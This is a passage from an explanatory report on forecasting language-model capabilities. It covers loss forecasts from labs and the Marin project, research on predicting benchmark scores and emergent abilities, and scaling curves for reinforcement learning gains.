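Chen and the critic were probably talking about different things. GPT-4.5 could have matched its predicted loss and still disappointed customers who compared it with cheaper models, or with reasoning models that were better at mathematics and code. A forecaster at OpenAI who knew only the expected loss would have had little warning of that reception.

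### Which forecasts reach the public

These cases are few, and the labs chose them. When a lab publishes a forecast only after seeing the result, it can leave out the forecasts that failed. Suppose a lab privately forecasts ten benchmark scores, and each forecast has a 30% chance of coming close. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will come close, and the lab can publish that one. There is no evidence that Meta did this with ARC Challenge, but readers cannot rule it out.

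This worry is smaller for GPT-4, because final loss was the obvious quantity for OpenAI to forecast and the company volunteered both the miss on the easiest HumanEval problems and the reversal on Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before training future large models, and hoped this would become common in the field. It does not appear to have published such a register since.

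The cases are also unrepresentative because these developers had worked to make their models predictable. OpenAI built GPT-4's training system to behave the same way at different sizes because it could not do much trial and error on the full model. Meta chose a standard architecture for Llama 3 over a newer type, partly because the newer type might have made training less stable. A lab that took more risks with its design would have less reason to trust its scaling curve.

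### Forecasts that Marin registered in public

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. It publishes its experiments as it goes, including the ones that go wrong. When its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable partway through training, Marin published an account of what happened and how the team fixed it. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026), one of the project's founders, recalls that the team had launched that run with largely improvised settings.

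Marin then began to build ladders and post forecasts. Three of its runs have a result to compare with a target for the final loss:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest model | 25 billion | 600 billion | 1 × 10^23 | within 0.2% |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion (16 billion active) | 1 trillion | about 1 × 10^23 | within 1% |
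| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion active) | 10 trillion | about 1.2 × 10^23 | within 1% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. The Delphi figure comes from Marin's model card, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The team made that forecast with 300 times less compute than the run itself used, and registered it in advance. Before launching the 129-billion-parameter run, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

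A 1% error in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. If the irreducible part were 1.82, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, only 0.43 of the predicted 2.252 would be reducible, and 1% of the total would be about 5% of the reducible part. If the reducible part also fell with compute at the rate Chinchilla's does, a lab would need about a third more compute to lower the loss by that much. On the same assumptions, Delphi's 0.2% error corresponds to a compute difference of roughly 6%.

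Marin's largest run so far trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and used about 25 times the compute of the earlier runs. The team based its forecast on runs 300 times smaller. In September 2026 Hall wrote that training was matching the predictions, and that the team knew "almost exactly" what model it would get. Pretraining finished on November 5.

That forecast will be harder to score than the earlier ones. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) presents the prediction as a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. The team did later change the mix of training data. If the model beats the forecast, those changes may be the reason, so the result will be weak evidence of how accurate the original curve was.

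The small runs helped make the large run more predictable, in addition to forecasting its results. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes looking for faults that nobody had thought to test for. One design for the embedding layer seemed fine until the team raised that layer's learning rate by a fifth, and the largest spikes in its training signal went from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. The team then changed the design. Dial also held any large departure from the earlier architectures to a higher standard, because the evidence that those architectures trained smoothly would no longer apply.

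A model can hit its loss target without being competitive. Snowball came within 1% of its target with no loss spikes. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports the team's own estimate that, even after further training, Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The forecast had compared Snowball with smaller models built by Marin, not with the other models its users could download.

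The "performance" that Open Athena predicted for the 535-billion-parameter model is a kind of loss, measured on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many different sources. For Delphi, the team also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the mathematics test GSM8K, using a two-step method like Meta's. It had little alternative to this method, because models trained with less than about 10^21 operations scored near chance on such tests, even while the probabilities they gave to the right answers steadily improved.

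## Experiments on predicting benchmark scores

Researchers have studied how loss relates to benchmark scores since 2022. Most of their models are far smaller than a lab's best, but they publish both the forecasts that missed and those that came close.

### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden jump

Many tasks consist of steps that all have to be right. If a task has 20 steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step therefore takes the model from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

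Forecasting is hardest at the lower end of this curve. A model that succeeds on 50% of steps completes about one task in a million, and at 60% it completes about one in 27,000. On a test of 100 tasks it would almost certainly score zero at both rates, even though it had improved a good deal.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which ties the example to loss:

success rate = e^(−20 × loss per step)

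The three success rates per step correspond to losses of 0.105, 0.051 and 0.010 nats. If the loss per step falls smoothly with compute, a forecaster who knows the number of steps can calculate when the score will start to rise sharply. For a real task, such as fixing a fault in a large program, nobody knows the number of steps, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

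### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved in a similar way at about 10^23. In both cases, extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted that the larger models would also score close to zero.

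One of their cases shows how developers can misread such a curve. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

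Wei and colleagues noted that better data or training can lower these thresholds. They also found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not moved. They concluded that scores can mask improvement, but that this did not explain the jumps or let anyone predict where they would occur.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit sum right 50% of the time, it gets the whole sum right 6% of the time. That rises to 41% at 80% per digit and 81% at 95%. Steady progress therefore looks like a leap on a test that accepts only perfect answers, but not on one that gives credit for each digit. According to Quanta Magazine,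 the team found this kind of gradual improvement when it rescored addition problems. A small test can also make progress look sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero.

The reply explained much, but not all, of the evidence. Many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had listed occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers in which small errors could accumulate. People also often care about the metric that gives no partial credit, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A metric that gives partial credit provides earlier warning, but forecasters still have to work out what its scores imply for complete answers.

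Some abilities may also have real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The problem is artificial, but the threshold does not depend on the choice of metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points to differences between training runs that start from different random numbers. Their scores can fall into two clusters, one for runs that acquire the ability and one for runs that do not, even if the average over many runs rises gradually. A lab usually trains its largest model once, so a good forecast of the average could still be wrong for that model.

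In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues finetuned small models on examples of a task, which made the jump in performance appear in less capable models. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate where the jump would occur without finetuning. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the method could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. It works only for abilities that already have a test.

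### Why accuracy is harder to predict than likelihood

On many multiple-choice tests the model does not write anything. The tester looks up the probability it gives to each option and marks the question as correct if the right option comes out highest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation through its stages, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks:

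1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer.
4. Score 1 if the right option has the highest probability, and 0 if it does not.

At each stage, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change the ranking of the models. At the third, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely.

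This loss of correlation occurs because accuracy also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, it gets the question right. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong answer, it gets the question wrong, yet its loss on the right answer is the same. A larger model can even have a lower loss on the right answer than a smaller model but miss a question the smaller one gets right. For example, the smaller model might give the right answer 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while the larger model gives them 4% and 5%.

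Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to right and wrong options tend to rise together, perhaps because better models learn what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude. The team suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but left open whether this could be done accurately enough.

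They also tried the Brier score, which changes gradually because it is calculated from the model's probabilities. It did not restore the lost correlation, since it too depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong answers. This makes the 2023 argument less useful for forecasting, because a smoother metric can remove a jump from the chart without making the result easier to predict.

### How many tasks scale reliably

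Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often scores follow a simple trend. They trained no models of their own, but reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. A task counted as predictable if its scores stayed close to this curve:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to each task. Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) passed. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

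The 39% figure can't be generalized to all abilities. The count includes sudden jumps among the failures, although an S-curve fitted afterward might describe them well. A task can also be predictable in one experiment but not in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second project, and three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of results, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

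The relationship between loss and benchmark scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. When researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models with the same loss trained on the C4 dataset. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Someone using the loss to choose between the datasets could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the test text.

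### Predicting a score directly from compute

In a two-step forecast like Meta's for Llama 3, an error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score, and the size of that error depends on where the model is on the S-curve. Suppose lowering the loss by 0.1 nats raises a score from 50% to 62%. On the same curve, the same change would raise a score of 95% by less than two points. Scores near the top are therefore easy to predict, even from a poor forecast of the loss.

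A team at Apple left out the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted accuracy straight to compute:

−ln(*Q*) = A / C^α

*Q* is the accuracy, *C* is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the team first subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the rest, so a score of 70% on a test with four options becomes 60%. If α is 0.3, successive tenfold increases in compute raise *Q* from 1% to 10%, 31%, 56% and then 75%. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming score, but it predicts the ordinary average that people quote instead of the geometric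 mean.

The law also has the same form as the formula for the 20-step task. If every question took the same number of independent steps, and the loss per step fell as a power of compute, accuracy would follow this law. But real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the law fits.

To test the law, they fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was two percentage points. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method.

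In Apple's runs, measures such as the loss and the probability of the right answer explained more than 95% of the variation in overall accuracy. The trouble with wrong answers may therefore make results on individual questions erratic while leaving the average over a whole benchmark fairly regular, at least for models trained with the same recipe.

The forecast applies only under strict conditions. Krajewski and colleagues had to exclude runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too erratic to fit. They predicted scores immediately after pretraining, and later training can change those scores a great deal. When they trained only on C4, a dataset of general web text, the law still worked for eight tests, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance.

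In a smaller experiment, the prediction error on common-sense reasoning was much larger for a model with a different recipe. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) used versions of two Llama 2 models to fit a formula that predicts scores from compute and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For the largest Llama 2, trained with about five times the compute, the formula was off by at most about three points on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. For Google's small Gemma 2 model, it was off by 26 points on common-sense reasoning.

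### Written answers and noisy tests

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of much of what people use models for, such as writing programs or solving problems. None of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data required the model to write its own answer. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks that do. The researchers tested the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

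The researchers let the models try each problem many times and measured "pass-at-k", the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

The team tried to predict the results of the Pythia model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. A law based on compute worked only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the limit was closer to a factor of 30. Even within that range, the forecasts were rough. For one attempt and for 100 attempts per problem, the typical error was around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which would turn a true rate of 5% into a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

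Another version of the law uses the probability that a model gives to a reference solution written in advance. Its constants barely changed when the team fitted them to models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. This version might let a lab forecast much further ahead, but only if the lab could predict, before training, the probability that the target model will give to the reference solution. The final forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other laws.

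Part of the error in any forecast comes from noise in the benchmark scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores fluctuate near the end of a training run, when the model is hardly changing. Over the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the ARC Challenge score varied by 1.7 points. Such fluctuations limit how accurate a forecast can be, because the target score depends on exactly when training stops.

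A team at the Allen Institute for AI used models with up to about 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. The table gives the prediction errors as percentages of the true value. The right-hand column gives the errors for predicting the loss on the correct answers instead of the score.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted score | Error in predicted loss on correct answers |
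|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The loss was easier to predict on 73% of the benchmarks, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming. But predicting how many programs will run correctly also requires converting the loss into a pass rate, and the table does not include the error from that conversion.

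Test scores can also mislead a lab that only wants to know which of two datasets is better. Heineman and colleagues checked how often two datasets ranked in the same order for models with 150 million parameters as for models with 1 billion. On HellaSwag, the order matched for 74% of pairs when they compared accuracy and for 95% when they compared loss on the correct answers. Scores on 16 selected MMLU subjects ranked datasets more reliably than scores on all 57, partly because several of the noisiest subjects contain many faulty questions.

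### Models with equal loss

If benchmark scores are this unreliable, a lab might prefer to compare models by pretraining loss alone. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested when that is reliable. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) and changed one part of the training recipe at a time. For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

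The training data affected the relationship most by far. Model size, the optimiser's settings and the length of text the model could process at once had almost no effect, and the tokeniser and architecture had a small effect. Even Mamba, which works very differently from a transformer, followed nearly the same curve as Llama when both were trained on the same text. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

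| Model | Training data | Average loss on ordinary text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on ordinary text, but the one trained on educational pages does far better on MMLU's answers and slightly worse on HellaSwag's. An average over all tokens hides such differences. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *Capability Salience Vector* by giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. They learned the weights from existing models and predicted scores on six benchmarks with a typical error of about three points.

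Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues assumed that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when the data are the same. They checked this on their pre-norm and post-norm networks, using several tests easy enough for small models, and accuracy followed the same trend in both designs. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for hard tasks or for the largest models.

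Even if the rule holds, it does not show which ability will appear at which loss. Suppose a lab's best model has a loss of 1.90 and the lab plans one with a loss of 1.80. If a cheaper architecture also reaches 1.90 on the same data, the lab can expect roughly the abilities it has already seen. But no model trained on that data has reached 1.80, so the lab could be confident that two designs would be equally capable at that loss and still not know what either could do. In a small example from Mayilvahanan's results, a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, though its loss on the correct answers fell along a regular curve. That curve alone does not show where accuracy will start to rise.

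The rule is still useful for choosing a training recipe. Lourie and colleagues point out that a lab that keeps its data fixed can pick the architecture that reaches any given loss with the least compute, without knowing which abilities the model will have at that loss.

### How far ahead a score can be predicted

The best-supported forecasts are for models trained with only five to seven times the compute of the smaller models used to make the forecast. In that range, a lab can expect to predict the average score on a familiar benchmark to within a few points, provided it keeps its training recipe and data fixed and its smaller models already score clearly above chance. For written answers to mathematics problems, Pythia's results suggest that rough forecasts remain possible up to about 100 times the compute. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 spanned a much larger increase in compute, but Meta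 had to use its older Llama 2 models to make it.

These distances are short compared with the jumps labs have made. OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase between whole-numbered GPTs is at the limit of what worked for Pythia. A lab can shorten the distance by training a larger trial model, but a trial run within a factor of 100 of the final model uses at least 1% as much compute as the final run, and one within a factor of 6.7 uses about 15%.

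Researchers cannot yet use scaling experiments to reliably predict an ability on which every trial model scores zero, unless they can measure progress on its parts and know how the parts combine. This problem is especially likely with long tasks, because a small model may fail every attempt even while improving at each step. The public experiments also provide little evidence about models near the frontier, since they mostly use older tests and models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

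In predicting benchmark scores, a lab's main advantage over outsiders is its own series of models of increasing scale, trained on its own data. Outsiders can copy the formulas, but the constants depend on the training text, which labs rarely disclose. With this series, a lab can better forecast the next model's scores on tests its current models can partly pass.

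## Experiments on predicting gains from reinforcement learning

A forecast of pretraining loss, or of benchmark scores at the end of pretraining, leaves out what reinforcement learning (RL) will add. In a typical RL run on mathematics, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

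The scaling laws for pretraining do not apply to reinforcement learning (RL). They describe the loss on a fixed kind of text, whereas developers usually measure RL progress by the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100% and depends on which problems the developer picked. In *GlyphBench* (2026), researchers trained the same small model on 100 mathematics problems and, separately, on 100 programming problems. The mathematics reward rose quickly and levelled off, while the programming reward rose more slowly and erratically. *GlyphBench* warns against comparing the two reward levels, because the problems and the programs that check the answers differ.

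The training data also change during a run, since the model learns from its own answers. The base model matters from the first step, because it gets no training signal from problems it never solves.

### The curves OpenAI published with o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. One chart plotted accuracy against training compute, and the other against the compute the model used to answer, which grows as it thinks for longer. Accuracy rose fairly steadily in both charts, but the compute axis was logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that steady gains on such a chart require exponentially more compute.

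Suppose a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points. Ten times the compute would give 70% and a hundred times would give 90%, but a thousand times would give 110%, which is impossible. The gains must shrink at some point, and a chart that ends earlier does not show where that point is.

OpenAI did not say clearly what the training axis of its o1 chart measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it was probably RL compute alone, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with their pretraining largely unfinished. If so, the chart covers RL on only one base model and does not show how a better base model would have changed the line.

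The gains also varied greatly by subject. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME with one attempt per problem, and o1 scored 74.4%. On a test of graduate-level science, the physics score rose from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 92.8% for o1, but the biology score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some writing and language tasks. A forecaster could have extended the AIME curve a little to predict later AIME scores, but would have needed separate evidence to predict performance in biology or writing.

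Even the AIME score depended on how much computation OpenAI used to answer each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

### A curve with a ceiling

RL budgets then grew quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. This team, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on finding out whether early results from an RL run predict later ones. It used an S-shaped curve:

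R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, which the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Together, C_mid and *B* describe how efficiently the run uses its compute.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems and had the model answer each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The team usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises rapidly at first and follows the curve only later.

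In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the prediction. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so they treat differences of less than about two points as noise.

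The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the type of curve used. When the team fitted a power law to the first half of the longest run, it gave a ceiling of 100%. An S-curve fitted to the same data gave 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but did not change the S-curve's.

### What raises the ceiling

Some changes to a run raised its ceiling, and others mainly changed how quickly the run reached it. The table gives the fitted constants for several runs. The standard run used the 8-billion-parameter model, 768 answers per training step, and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer.

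| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens per answer | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

A lab that relies on a short trial can therefore make the wrong choice. Based on these constants, the standard run had made about 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with 2,048 answers per step had made 37%. A lab that compared pass rates at that point would have rejected the run with the higher ceiling.

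The rule for turning rewards into model updates and the numerical precision also affected the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Choices such as how to average over answers, how to rescale rewards and which problems to repeat mostly affected speed.

These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The reversals mainly affected speed. The ceiling stayed within the two-point margin, even without the more precise final layer. A fitted ceiling therefore describes the whole recipe, so a lab can't add up the gains measured for separate changes.

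A curve also cannot predict that training will break down. The team's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Breakdowns often came when 10% to 15% of answers were being cut off at the length limit, so tracking that share would have given staff a warning that the pass rate alone did not.

### Two forecasts from the same early results

The ceiling is hard to estimate early in a run. Suppose a lab plans to spend 100,000 GPU-hours on a run that starts at a pass rate of 20%, and has finished the first tenth. Two curves fit the results so far:

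| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, C_mid 10,000, B 1.5 | Ceiling 80%, C_mid 17,000, B 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| 5,000 | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| 50,000 | 56.7% | 68.2% |
| 100,000 | 58.8% | 74.6% |

Over the first 10,000 hours, the curves are never more than 0.4 points apart. Chance alone can move a pass rate measured on 16,000 answers by about that much, so the lab could not tell which curve was right. By 20,000 hours the gap would be 3.6 points, large enough to notice, and by the end of the run it would be almost 16 points.

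Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of their runs were too short to reveal the ceiling, so they left it out and fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. This works over a limited range but must eventually overestimate the pass rate.

Choosing between a straight line and an S-curve means predicting whether gains will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two shapes were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the same base model trained on mathematics and programming followed the S-curve and levelled off.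 The forecasts matched mathematics scores well in both runs but were less reliable for programming and planning.

### Longer extrapolations in games

The largest successful extrapolation in this recent work comes from game-playing agents, which are much simpler than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained separate agents on a range of compute budgets, much as labs do in a pretraining ladder. An agent's average game score extrapolated poorly because scores do not rise smoothly as an agent learns.

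The team therefore compared agents in pairs. Both agents played the same levels, and the one with more points won each level. The team used the win rates to give every agent an Elo rating. The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the game Craftax, ten times the compute added 224 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the stronger agent wins nearly four out of five levels. This linear trend predicted ratings well for agents trained with up to 100 times more compute.

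An Elo rating predicts which of two agents will do better, but not what new abilities the better one will have. Zheng and colleagues also found a range of compute in Craftax where the best model size shrank as compute grew, against the overall trend. They argue that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment.

### How the base model changes the gain

Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to results from one base model. Their larger model surpassed the smaller one's best results with a sixth of the RL compute, but they could not have predicted this from the curves alone before the larger model's run began. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) lists the choice of base model and the effect of different training problems among the main questions the study left open.

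Shen and colleagues tackled the first of these questions with chess, where they could afford to repeat both stages of training many times. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the team derived this formula:

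pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

C_RL is the compute spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function *f* gives the pass rate at the reference amount, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If *f* is 40% and *g* is 5 percentage points, a model that gets ten times the reference compute should reach 45%.

Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL. As RL compute grew, the correlation between the models' ranking by loss and their ranking by pass rate rose from 0.93 to 0.99. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute was larger for models that had seen more text in pretraining and slightly larger for those with more parameters. The formula also gave good predictions of progress for runs the team had left out of the fit, based on their measured pretraining loss. The pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model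 trained on mathematical text, which the team saved at 14 points during pretraining, running RL from each one.

These results suggest that a lab that already forecasts loss accurately can use it to help predict what RL will achieve. But the models in each experiment learned from one kind of text, and models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities. The largest model had only 1 billion parameters. The chess results also suggest that a lab should give RL a larger share of its compute as its total budget grows, from roughly 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If that holds for larger models, capability forecasts will increasingly depend on RL.

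### Tasks outside the training set

The held-back problems in Khatri's study came from the same collection as the training problems. AIME scores generally rose with the pass rate on the held-back problems, but in runs with few answers per training step, scores on outside tests stalled while that pass rate kept rising.

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. The researchers then compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies across 16 answers to the same question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They concluded that RL makes a model favour some strategies over others, which helps on tasks that suit those strategies and hurts on tasks that need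 different ones. To use this explanation to make a forecast, a lab would have to know which strategies a run will favour and which ones each new task needs.

Gains can also extend well beyond the training tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, an already capable model, on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points. The paper attributes this to better habits for carrying work through to the end, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The 20-point gain is the least certain because that benchmark had only 20 tasks, of which the model completed one before training and five after.

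Training on open-ended requests may improve mathematics and programming more than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compared mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, with open-ended requests, where another model has to judge it. Training on chat requests with a judging model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. But continued gains on open-ended requests required the judging model, and levelled off when only a program checked the answers. The experiments used small models answering in a single turn, so the result may not hold for agents that work for hours.

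### From one run to a finished model

Labs report smooth progress in large RL runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the pass rate on training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of training steps, along with smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Meta calls these gains predictable but does not report having forecast them.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL programme that improved steadily over thousands of steps, even though the team kept changing the training plan. The team raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When runs collapsed because of small numerical errors, or when a better base model became available, the team trained a base model on successful answers from the earlier run and continued from there. It also trained three specialist models, for science and competitive programming, for agentic coding,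 and for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into one. Each new base model or length limit could have changed the ceiling on performance, so a curve fitted to the first few hundred steps would have reflected a training plan that the team later abandoned.

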